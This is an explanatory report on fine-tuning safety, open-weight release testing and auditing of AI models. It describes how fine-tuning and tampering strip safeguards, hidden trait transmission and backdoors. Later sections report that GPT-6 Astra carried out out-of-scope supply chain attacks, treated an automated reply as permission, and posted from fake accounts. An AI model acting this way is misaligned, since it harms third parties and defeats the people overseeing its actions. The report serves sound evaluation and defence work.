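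It is less clear how often a real company would cause broad misalignment by accident. A company's own code has flaws, but not in every example. Most of the datasets that produced this misalignment were at least partly written by other models. One study found it using incorrect answers written by people, but the affected models also tended to become incoherent, which users would probably notice.

Inspecting training data won't always reveal whether it will make a model misaligned. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* found that training a model on number sequences from a misaligned model could make it misaligned too, even after researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A company that fine-tunes on another model's output should therefore consider which model generated it.

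### What predicts it, and whether repairs last

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that bad behaviour learned in fine-tuning spreads most to prompts that resemble the training data. They offer this as a simpler account than the common explanation, which they dispute, that the model takes on an "evil persona". They measured how far each of 822 prompts was from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations, then fine-tuned the models and rated how evil their answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73. When they instead prompted a model to play an evil character, this pattern disappeared.

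Both the form and the content of the data affected misalignment. Rewriting bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. Betley and colleagues had similarly found that GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when asked to respond in a code format.

The correlation of −0.73 probably exaggerates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt. Li and colleagues averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that gave the best result. For three of their four datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for an evil answer. Still, the finding suggests that a company could sensibly start by checking the prompts most like its own training data.

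That advice matters even more after someone has tried to repair a model. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three common remedies: mixing harmless examples into the bad data, training on good behaviour afterwards, and "inoculation", or telling the model during training that the bad behaviour is wanted so that the behaviour doesn't become a general habit. All three could make a model look repaired on standard questions. But when a prompt contained cues from the original bad data, the model was as broadly misaligned as an untreated one.

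*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts doubt on repairs that seem very quick. A few good examples at first appeared to erase emergent misalignment almost at once, but most of this effect depended on the good and bad examples having answers of different lengths. When the researchers equalised the lengths, they could move the model back and forth between misalignment and good behaviour. Guo and colleagues' ten-example repair concerned refusals, not emergent misalignment, so these results don't refute it, but they are a good reason to test it on a wider range of prompts.

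### Fine-tuning methods that preserve safety

Preventing the damage looks more promising than repairing it. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treat lost refusals as a case of forgetting and borrow methods from continual learning, the study of how to teach a model new tasks without losing old ones. Their best all-round method, Dark Experience Replay (DER), stores some harmful prompts along with the safe model's raw scores for each possible next token. Fine-tuning then minimises

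error on the company's data + λ · average of |f(x) − z|²

where x is a stored prompt, z is the safe model's scores, and f(x) is the current model's scores. The second term penalises the model for drifting away from its old response to harmful requests, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, change the updates instead. At each step, their method, safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), calculates one gradient for the company's task and another from a single example of a refusal. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the task update that lies along the main safety directions:

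G_new = G_task − U Uᵀ G_task

The columns of U are those directions. If there is no conflict, the update goes ahead unchanged.

| Method, model and task | Harmful requests that succeed, ordinary fine-tuning | The same, with the method | Task score, ordinary fine-tuning | The same, with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DER, Llama 2 7B, mathematics | 66.0% | 0.5% | 24.8 | 22.0 |
| DER, Llama 2 7B, programming | 46.4% | 0.5% | 20.7 | 18.9 |
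| SPF, Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 7.6% | 0.0% | 84.9 | 84.7 |
| SPF, Llama 3.1 8B, database queries | 28.5% | 0.0% | 98.3 | 98.0 |

Both methods reduce performance on the task itself only slightly, but DER also makes the model refuse more harmless requests that look harmful. When Alssum and colleagues fine-tuned on mathematics data of which a tenth was harmful, the DER model refused 14.4% of these requests, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. A model trained with a gentler method refused only 3.0%, but its protection collapsed when the harmful share rose to a fifth. SPF may also add refusals. Mistral 7B answered 23.6% of harmful requests before any fine-tuning and only 4.2% after fine-tuning on database queries with SPF.

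Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss of safety to conflicting gradients, but Guo and colleagues' results cast doubt on this as the main cause. Springer and colleagues argue that blocking updates along a fixed set of directions fails once curvature has changed which directions affect safety. SPF partly addresses this problem by finding the directions again at every step. Its proof still allows some drift, since an update of size η can raise the safety error by an amount proportional to η². The method could work well in practice even if its theory is incomplete.

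A third approach penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point, using the same kind of penalty as in reinforcement learning. *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) strengthens the penalty whenever a batch of training data looks risky. After training on openly harmful data, five models with 3 to 8 billion weights answered about 97% of harmful requests without protection and between 1.7% and 9.1% with this varying penalty. A fixed penalty reduced the figure to between 4.3% and 14.0%, so most of the benefit came from having any penalty. This is convenient for a small firm because a fixed penalty is easier to set up.

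### Who can apply these methods and fixes

All of these methods change the training procedure, so whoever runs the training decides whether to use them. Alssum et al. and Zhang et al. designed theirs for a provider that fine-tunes models on its customers' data. Such a provider controls everything except the data, so it can apply DER or SPF to every job, even if the customer doesn't know about the problem, and test each adapted model before releasing it. A customer can't add SPF to a service that doesn't offer it.

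A developer of open-weight models can publish the same method with a set of safety examples and recommended settings, but can't make anyone use them. Technical difficulty seldom stops a firm from using them. A firm with the weights can calculate the original-model scores that DER needs, and in one test 50 stored examples worked nearly as well as 250. SPF needs one example and, according to Zhang and colleagues, little extra computing power. But the firm has to know that harmless training can weaken a model's safety, and care enough to accept a slightly lower task score or a few more refusals.

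Patches spread in the same uneven way. When a developer corrects a flaw in a model's weights, it publishes a new version. A firm that has adapted the old version must download the new one, repeat its fine-tuning and test the result. Adding the developer's correction directly to the adapted weights would be quicker, but it might not work, because the effect of a change depends on the current values of the weights.

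Many adapted models also have further adaptations built on them, and each maintainer has to adopt a fix before the next one can. If half the maintainers at each step adopted it, only one copy in eight would have the fix after three steps.

A provider that hosts customers' fine-tuned models has some of the same work, since new weights don't automatically include each customer's fine-tuning. But the provider knows which fine-tuned models exist, can repeat the training if it has kept the examples, and can use its classifiers to cover all of these models in the meantime.

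### Keeping a model honest and controllable

A company that wants an honest model can't rely on refusal tests. Betley and colleagues' insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, but they were more willing to deceive and did worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The experiments with the preservation methods DER, SPF and the adaptive penalty measured harmful answers but not honesty or acceptance of shutdown. DER's formula would work just as well with stored examples of honest answers or of an agent stopping when told to, but that needs testing.

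An owner of open weights is well placed to detect and limit the safety lost in fine-tuning. A hospital that adapts a model to summarise patient notes can keep the original, give both versions the same notes and compare how often each invents a symptom. It can also choose a training method that preserves safety, examine the activations for changes, and go back to the original if the new version is worse. A customer who fine-tunes a closed model can compare answers too, but depends on the provider for the other steps.

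None of this happens by default. The hospital may judge the adapted model only by how well it writes summaries, and the original developer won't know that the copy exists. If fine-tuning has made the model less honest, the doctors who read its summaries may be the first people able to notice.

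## Testing an open-weight model before release

A developer can't monitor or recall published weights, so it has to find out before release how the model could behave after someone modifies it. Developers usually test safety by sending harmful requests to the finished model and counting the refusals, but this measures only how the unmodified model behaves.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests OpenAI ran before it released gpt-oss. One test requires long written answers about creating biological threats, and human experts score about 20% on it. The model OpenAI planned to release scored about zero because it refused to answer. After the researchers trained it further, it scored higher than the experts.

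The thing to test is therefore the range of models that people could make from the release. The range includes copies without refusals, copies with extra training in a dangerous subject, copies connected to tools such as a web browser, and copies that somebody has damaged by accident. Nobody can test them all. But a developer can look for the most dangerous ones that particular groups of people could make, in five steps:

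1. Name the people who might misuse the model, and estimate their skills and budgets.
2. Measure the model's dangerous abilities with its safeguards removed.
3. Measure how much effort it takes to weaken the safeguards.
4. Compare the result with what those people can already get elsewhere.
5. Decide whether to release the weights, to whom and when.

### Who might change the model

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. A useful test therefore estimates who could do this and what it would cost them.

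The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Concordia AI and Z.ai, 2026) divides the possible actors into four groups. Concordia AI is a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai develops the GLM models. The table pairs each group with a test that would cover it.

| Actor | What this actor can do with a download | A test that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Run the model, or a copy that someone else has modified, and use published jailbreaks | Known prompt attacks on the model as shipped |
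| Skilled developer | Fine-tune or edit the model on a single machine | Refusals and knowledge after cheap tampering |
| Professional team | Fine-tune the whole model and build agents around it | Ability with tools after longer training |
| Well-resourced actor | Use private data and about as much computing power as a developer's own team | Training aimed at the dangerous subject itself |

One group can share a modified copy with all the others, so the developer should plan for the most capable group that might do so, even if nearly everyone who downloads the model is in the group in the first row. The largest open-weight models are somewhat protected because few people have the computing power to fine-tune them.

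### Measuring the safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, propose a simple measure of dangerous ability:

usable dangerous capability = knowledge × compliance

Knowledge is the share of questions the model gets right on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related subjects. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that it answers. The safety gap is the product of knowledge and compliance with the safeguards removed, minus the same product for the model as shipped. A better measure would use realistic dangerous questions and check the answers against an expert's, but Dombrowski and colleagues know of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous.

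Suppose a developer compares an ordinary model with one whose pretraining data it has filtered:

| Model (all numbers invented) | Knowledge | Compliance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, as shipped | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 |
| Ordinary, safeguards removed | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Filtered, as shipped | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Filtered, safeguards removed | 0.30 | at most 1 | at most 0.30 |

Both models look safe as shipped. Without safeguards, the ordinary model is at least twice as dangerous as the filtered one by this measure, and its safety gap is about 0.61. This understates the difference, because a model that guesses gets 0.25 on a test with four options. The knowledge score can be adjusted so that guessing scores zero, by subtracting 0.25 and dividing by 0.75. The products without safeguards are then 0.54 for the ordinary model and at most 0.07 for the filtered one.

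The level after refusals are removed is what matters for the release. The gap between that level and the level as shipped shows how much of the model's apparent safety depends on refusals. A small gap doesn't by itself mean the model is safe, because a model that already answers every dangerous request has no refusals to remove and therefore no gap.

Dombrowski and colleagues compared five Llama 3 models, with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights, before and after removing their safeguards. Scores on WMDP's biology questions rose with model size, from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards barely changed them. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, although the 70-billion-weight model complied much more often. Without safeguards, the models complied with up to 95%.

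For most of the original models, the product stayed below 0.05 regardless of size, but without safeguards it grew with size. If the smallest and largest models both complied 95% of the time, their products would be 0.52 and 0.81, or 0.38 and 0.76 after the correction for guessing. A developer that tested only the shipped versions would see similarly low products for both, even though the largest model has roughly twice the usable knowledge. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family followed the same pattern, but two families are too few to show that it holds generally.

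The product is a rough proxy. The knowledge questions are harmless, and a model may do worse on dangerous ones, which would make the product too high. The product also doesn't measure the quality of the writing. One method of removing safeguards lowered the quality of Llama models' answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with the smallest losses in the largest models. Another method hardly affected it.

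If a subject was filtered out of a model's training data, an obvious way around the filtering is to train the released model on that subject. Testing the model only as released doesn't cover this, so a developer that relies on filtering also has to test the model after such training, as O'Brien and colleagues did in *Deep Ignorance*.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues went further than removing refusals and tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's most effective training methods to represent the most sophisticated attackers.

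The researchers studied biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's internal safety rules also track AI self-improvement, but the researchers left it out because the model was not close to a dangerous level. Extra training brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero while preserving the model's scores on general science questions. The researchers then trained one version to solve biology problems with a web browser and another on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

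The researchers compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3, three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and, in biology, human experts. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker might get from it by jailbreaking.

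In biology, the retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the others. It remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was generally the most capable of the open-weight models. But when the researchers tested the released version of gpt-oss without a browser, another open-weight model already scored about as well on most tests.

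In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. Every version of gpt-oss scored at or below o3, and neither model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals did not help. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve three-quarters of them. A well-resourced attacker might manage that many when searching a private copy of a program for flaws, but on a live system they would probably attract attention.

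Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but would not significantly advance them. Their conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. OpenAI was evaluating its own model, but it published the study's design and at least one result that reflects poorly on its safeguards. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not cut the biology data in the same way.

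Casper and colleagues contrast this with the success of *Deep Ignorance* and suspect that the results of filtering depend on how a developer does it. They find it hard to be more precise because developers often don't publish how much text they removed. They also consider it an open problem whether dangerous abilities can emerge from text that a filter has passed as harmless. A developer therefore can't assume that filtering kept dangerous knowledge out of the model, and has to test for it.

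The study may still underestimate the worst case because the training sets were fairly small, the tools were simple, and the researchers didn't try to teach the model the material that the filter had removed. They gave none of the rival open-weight models the same extra training, which makes gpt-oss's contribution look larger than it was. In a release decision, overstating that contribution is safer than understating it.

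The conclusion applies to one model and to the alternatives available in August 2025. The same procedure could lead to a different decision for a model like Kimi K3, which has since completed a simulated attack on a company network.

### What tampering reveals that prompts miss

In its study, OpenAI assumed that the safeguards would be removed and measured what the model could do without them. A developer that has invested in safeguards also needs to know how well they hold up. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) show why testing with prompts is a poor way to measure this.

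They tested 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each with its knowledge of biology suppressed by one of eight methods. They attacked each version with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, and measured how much of the knowledge came back. The table gives the best version's scores on WMDP's biology questions, in per cent, for some of the methods.

| Method | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering |
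|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Circuit breakers | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 |
| ELM, an unlearning method | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |

Tampering brought back nearly all the knowledge that the circuit-breaker model seemed to have lost when tested only with prompts. All the fine-tuning attacks took 16 updates or fewer, and for six of the eight methods a single update raised the score by more than 25 points. TAR resisted tampering much better, but the TAR model could barely write fluent text.

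Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering could stand in for prompt attacks that nobody has thought of yet. The better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks in 64 of the 65 models. The UK's AISI then contributed its own prompt attack, which it kept secret from the researchers who had built the defences. Fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack in 60 of the 65 models.

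These counts are weaker evidence than 65 independent trials would be, because all 65 models started from the same Llama model and 64 of them are snapshots taken at intervals during eight kinds of training. In a smaller experiment with nine models, eight of them trained to refuse, fine-tuning again tended to do better than prompts.

The results suggest that a developer can keep the number of tests manageable. Three underlying factors explained 89% of the variation in how well the 11 attacks worked, so attacks that look different often exploit related weaknesses. A developer would probably learn more from a few attacks of different types than from many variations on one.

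### Watching the whole course of an attack

Most studies test a model before and after an attack and ignore what happens in between. Suppose one safeguard holds for 400 updates and another fails after 50, but both models are equally harmful after 500. A test at the end would rate the two safeguards the same. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, therefore measure safety and general ability every 100 updates and combine them into one score:

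tamper resistance = ∫ safety(t) · capability(t) dt

Here t is the point reached in the fine-tuning. Safety is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average score on three general tests. Multiplying the two at each point gives a model little credit for being safe after it has stopped being useful. The published scores amount to an average of this product over the whole attack.

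TAR did worst of 11 models by this standard, with an overall score of about 0.15. Its safety averaged 0.92 during the attacks, but its capability averaged only 0.14. Some of the other models' scores were too close to separate. A Llama model with a newer defence scored 0.321 and an undefended one scored 0.316, but each test had only 100 questions, which leaves a typical error of about five percentage points.

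The score also rates ignorant models too highly. A model that guesses on four-option tests gets 0.75 for safety and 0.25 for capability, for a product of about 0.19. A well-informed model that gets 70% of the biology questions and 65% of the general ones right scores almost the same, 0.30 × 0.65 ≈ 0.20. The measure therefore works best for comparing versions of the same model.

For a release decision, the worst result at any point during a fine-tuning attack matters more than the average. Dahlgren and Muhamed found that models didn't decline steadily during fine-tuning and sometimes recovered for a while. An attacker can save copies along the way and keep the one that best combines dangerous knowledge with general ability. Developers can find that copy too if they test the model throughout the attack.

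*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, covers forms of tampering that involve no training and take fewer resources. In its experiments, changing only the text surrounding a request or the model's internal activations substantially raised the rate of harmful answers. The three models used included one made by safety pretraining and one with a self-destruction safeguard. That safeguard is supposed to activate in response to harmful fine-tuning, so it can't help much against someone who never fine-tunes. The paper recommends testing prompts, activations and weights before release. It makes sense to begin with the attacks that take the fewest resources, since a safeguard that fails against those gives little protection, however long it survives fine-tuning.

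None of these tests covers honesty or acceptance of shutdown. A developer could fairly easily cover both by fine-tuning copies of the model on typical business data and repeating its honesty and shutdown tests on each copy.

### What a failed attack can show

A successful attack proves that the released model can become at least as dangerous as the attacked version. A failed attack proves much less, because no one can try every possible attack. Che and colleagues point out that there are vastly more 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe, and there are even more ways to change billions of weights.

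Statistics can put a limit on one kind of surprise. If n independent attempts of the same kind all fail, the developer can be 95% confident that the chance of success per attempt is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 failures, the chance that an attempt succeeds could still be as high as 1%, which is enough for someone who can keep trying. The formula also covers only attempts like those in the test, not a method that someone invents next year, when the weights will still be in circulation.

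Concordia AI and Z.ai write that tests with prompts give a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, while simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds". Strictly, simulated tampering also gives a lower bound, because a better attacker might achieve more. But it can serve as an upper estimate for weaker attackers. If a strong team with plenty of money and good data can't make a model dangerous, a less skilled team with the same methods probably can't either. Che and colleagues compare this to designing a building for several times its expected load.

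A developer can therefore support a claim such as "A team of ten specialists with $2 million of computing power and the methods known in August could not raise the model above this score." The numbers are invented, but the claim has the right form because it includes the attacker, the budget, the date and the measure. It becomes outdated as computing gets cheaper and methods improve, so the developer needs a margin between the measured score and the level it considers dangerous.

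### Comparing the model with what is already available

The fourth step estimates the model's marginal risk. Concordia AI and Z.ai, citing Kapoor and colleagues (2024), say this risk is minimal if the model only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible. According to Bengio and colleagues, a broad consensus had formed by January 2025 that the risks of openness should be judged in marginal terms.

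Under this argument, developers don't have to prove that a model is harmless, which would be impossible for any general-purpose technology. Critics also have to say what a criminal could do with the new model that they couldn't do with a search engine or last year's model. But the answer depends heavily on what the new model is compared with. A closed model behind classifiers and account bans isn't equivalent to an open-weight model of the same ability. OpenAI's comparison with a version of o3 without refusals assumes that an attacker could get that much help from the closed service. If the service's safeguards work well, the comparison understates the significance of the open release.

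Other open-weight models are a better comparison, provided that the tester tampers with them in the same way. But this approach lets the least careful developer set the standard for the rest. Once that developer has released a dangerous model, the others can release similar ones and truthfully say that they add little risk.

Small increases also accumulate. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 0.40 on some measure of dangerous ability, and developers agree that a new release may score at most 0.03 higher than the best one available. Ten releases later the best score could be 0.70, although every release passed. A ceiling prevents this. If D is the new model's score after tampering and B is the best available model's score after the same tampering, a developer would release only if

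D − B ≤ 0.03 and D ≤ 0.55

The sixth release in the series would score 0.58 and fail. This is why Wallace and colleagues, who judged gpt-oss partly by its marginal risk, also want developers to consider absolute risk.

If one developer releases a model above the ceiling, a careful developer that withholds its own model gives up the benefits of release without removing the danger. The careful developer could reasonably argue that defenders should have its model too. This objection to the ceiling is strongest when the other model is as good and as easy to get, which the comparison can test. It does not apply to a model that would be the first to exceed the ceiling.

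### The decision to release

Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend a lower threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones. They would judge a closed model by what customers can get from it with its safeguards running, and an open-weight model by the most a well-resourced actor could get from it. For example, if a score of 0.50 is unacceptable and further training can add 0.10, an open-weight model reaches the limit when it scores 0.40 at release.

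A developer that has already measured the model after tampering shouldn't subtract the 0.10 again. It still has reason for some extra caution, because its own attacks may have been weaker than real ones and it can't reverse a mistake. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which in April 2025 withdrew an update that made its closed model GPT-4o flatter users excessively. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

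The framework sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even for versions without safeguards, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer limits access or widens it in stages. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. Concordia AI and Z.ai leave the boundaries to an overall judgement that also considers how well society could withstand the harm. Considering this is realistic, because better defences can make the same model less dangerous, but relying on an overall judgement gives a developer under commercial pressure a lot of room to decide that its model is green.

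They also suggest lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier, which saves small developers from expensive tests. But as the frontier advances, a model a year behind the best may be more dangerous than anything that existed when the developer set its rules. A fixed level of ability would therefore be a safer trigger for full testing.

The framework uses GLM-5.3 as its example of a staged release. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access and offered an API, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This account relies on Z.ai's own statement, and Z.ai helped write the framework that praises the release. Irregular's 13 scenarios also showed that the staged process didn't produce a model that refuses offensive tasks.

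A staged release mainly gives the developer time and information. Customers of a hosted version can reveal unexpected uses and weaknesses to jailbreaks, but not how the model behaves after tampering, because they don't have the weights. Only the developer or trusted testers with full access can find that out before the weights are published. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for a similar tiered system, in which developers share a model more widely as they demonstrate that it is safe.

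Few developers seem to test open-weight models thoroughly before release. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, argue that existing tests, mostly designed for closed models, miss the risks that public weights add. They compared 37 open-weight model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against their own proposals for better tests. Only one family met all four of the requirements they counted, and most met none.

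Dombrowski and colleagues had found much the same in July 2025. Meta said it had assessed its Llama models for weapons risks but published neither methods nor results, Alibaba reported a brief test of refusals, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations. Developers may do more testing than they publish, but someone deciding whether to build on a model, or how to defend against it, can use only the published tests.

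## Testing a closed model and comparing the two fairly

Anyone can download an open-weight model and repeat its developer's published tests, but outsiders can test a closed model only as far as its developer allows. A test result therefore means little unless the reader knows what the testers could see.

### Levels of access

Most outside testers of closed models can only send prompts and read the answers. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, compare this with deeper kinds of access:

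| Access | What the tester gets | What the tester can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only ("black-box") | Answers to any request | Examples of good and bad behaviour |
| Some internals ("grey-box") | A few internal numbers, such as the probability of each possible next token | How close the model came to a different answer |
| Full internals ("white-box") | Weights, activations and the ability to fine-tune | Hidden abilities, and what produces an answer |
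| Documents and staff ("outside-the-box") | Training data, code, internal test results, help from employees | Where a fault came from, and what the developer knew about it |

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can examine its internals, but the download doesn't include the documents describing how it was trained. An invited auditor may therefore know more about a closed model's training than the public knows about an open-weight model's.

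Time is another limit. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, and the UK's AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting evaluators prompt the model and see basic information about it for a minor update, giving them access to some internals for a large jump in ability, and giving them full access to internals when the release decision depends on the result.

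### Why prompts are not enough

A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so testers have to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues argue that testers will tend to miss failures with unusual triggers, such as backdoors, where a hidden cue switches on bad behaviour. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain its answers helps little, because its explanations often don't match the process that produced the answers.

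One example is a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. A tester who can only prompt the model can pose as a conservative and then as a liberal and compare the answers, but can't rule out that some other conversation would bring out the flattery. A tester who can also read the model's activations can use them to train a small classifier that predicts the user's politics. If no classifier can do this, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics. That is stronger evidence than the prompt test gives that the model won't adapt its answers to them.

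*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more value on testing with prompts. It treats access to a model's outputs as the minimum for an informative audit, because they show how the system would behave in practice, and notes that this access carries fewer risks than deeper kinds. Prompts are therefore the right way to find out what customers will encounter, but a poor way to find out what a model could do after a theft or a new jailbreak. Che and colleagues' Llama models, for example, seemed to have lost their biology knowledge until a few fine-tuning updates restored it.

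### Secrecy and security

Developers have good reasons to limit access. An auditor could leak trade secrets or the weights, and Charnock and colleagues add that even a model's next-token probabilities can reveal its size and design. A tester given a version of the model that never refuses requests could also misuse it.

Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can study a model's internals without taking a copy. The developer can run the auditor's software on its own servers and return only the results, or bring auditors into a secure room on its premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites on similar terms. Contracts can forbid disclosure, as they do for financial auditors. The developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because rival companies regularly try to hire them.

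These measures answer most of the objection. Some combinations of internal results would still let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so somebody has to settle disputes about individual requests. Attackers also target auditors. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an organisation that held several companies' secrets would attract more capable attackers.

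Testing can also cause harm directly. In July 2026, AISI was running a cyber evaluation with internet access and the developers' classifiers switched off when its security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network. AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. Deep access therefore requires a secure laboratory as well as a trustworthy auditor.

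### Results that go out of date

Even a careful test of a closed model may describe a product that no longer exists. Michaelov and colleagues note that providers retire old models and sometimes change current ones without announcing it. For instance, nobody can repeat the prime-number study, because both versions of GPT-3.5 it used are no longer available. Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that lets users choose an exact version, promises to keep it available and assures them that it stays the same.

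Developers' own figures change too. In the three weeks after OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on its newest flagship model, the company corrected some health results that a misconfigured test had distorted, updated several alignment tests, and openly listed these changes. The card also warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI launched.

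If a closed model once gave a dangerous answer, that failure was possible, even if the provider later changed the system. A claim about how often the model fails needs more support. A tester can at least record the date and version, and send the same few hundred requests at the start and end of the study. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, something changed in between.

A downloaded model's weights stay the same, but the software and hardware that run it can affect its answers. Testers of open-weight models need to record the software and hardware too, particularly if they use an outside host.

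### The bare model and the deployed system

A bare model is the set of weights without any filters around it. A deployed system is what a customer uses, including hidden instructions, classifiers and monitoring. For harmful requests, a simple approximation connects the two:

deployed rate = bare rate × share of harmful answers that the filters miss

If a model without filters answers 10% of harmful requests, and the filters miss 10% of those answers, the deployed system answers 1% of harmful requests. A customer can measure only that 1%, which doesn't show how much protection would remain if the filters failed or someone stole the weights.

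According to the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on the model without its production safeguards. An outsider who tests ChatGPT is testing the model with those safeguards, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

### What the GPT-6 Astra test measured

AISI's test of the same model before its release gave a much more alarming result. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI switched off the cyber classifiers and gave the model a security-testing task in a simulated environment. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply chain attack on targets outside the scope of its task, planting malicious code in software that others would install. The rate was 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

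Astra often asked for permission before attacking. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack.

This is good evidence about the bare model. No hostile user asked for these attacks, so they count as a failure of control rather than of refusal, and training alone did not prevent them. Comparing the three OpenAI models is also informative because they were given the same test.

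The 29.2% isn't the rate at which ChatGPT users would see such attacks. AISI notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, but it didn't measure how well they work. If they stopped 95% of the attacks (an invented figure), the rate in this test would fall to about 1.5%. This calculation leaves out the possibility that a blocked agent would try another route.

According to AISI, the main limitation is that Astra may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently because of it. After reviewing the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI still concluded that Astra could attempt the same thing outside a simulation. The test included no open-weight model, so it can't show whether closed models are better or worse in this respect.

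OpenAI's system card ranks Astra and Sol the other way round. It describes Astra as better at staying within its authorised scope, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The two findings can both be true, because a model may behave better on most ordinary work and worse in one kind of security test. A good average over everyday tasks therefore shouldn't reassure someone who plans to use Astra for security work.

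GPT-5.6 Sol may have completed fewer supply chain attacks than GPT-6 Astra in AISI's test partly because it is a weaker hacker. In a later test without safeguards, Astra broke into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). But Astra also did more of other unsanctioned things, including posting comments from fake accounts, which should take less skill.

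### Evaluators inside the companies

A few outsiders now get to see much more than a model's prompts and answers. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks in 2025, it read the unredacted version and an internal critique, and interviewed key employees. In March 2026, a METR employee finished three weeks of attacks on Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and reported several new weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published a similar study of OpenAI's monitoring in October.

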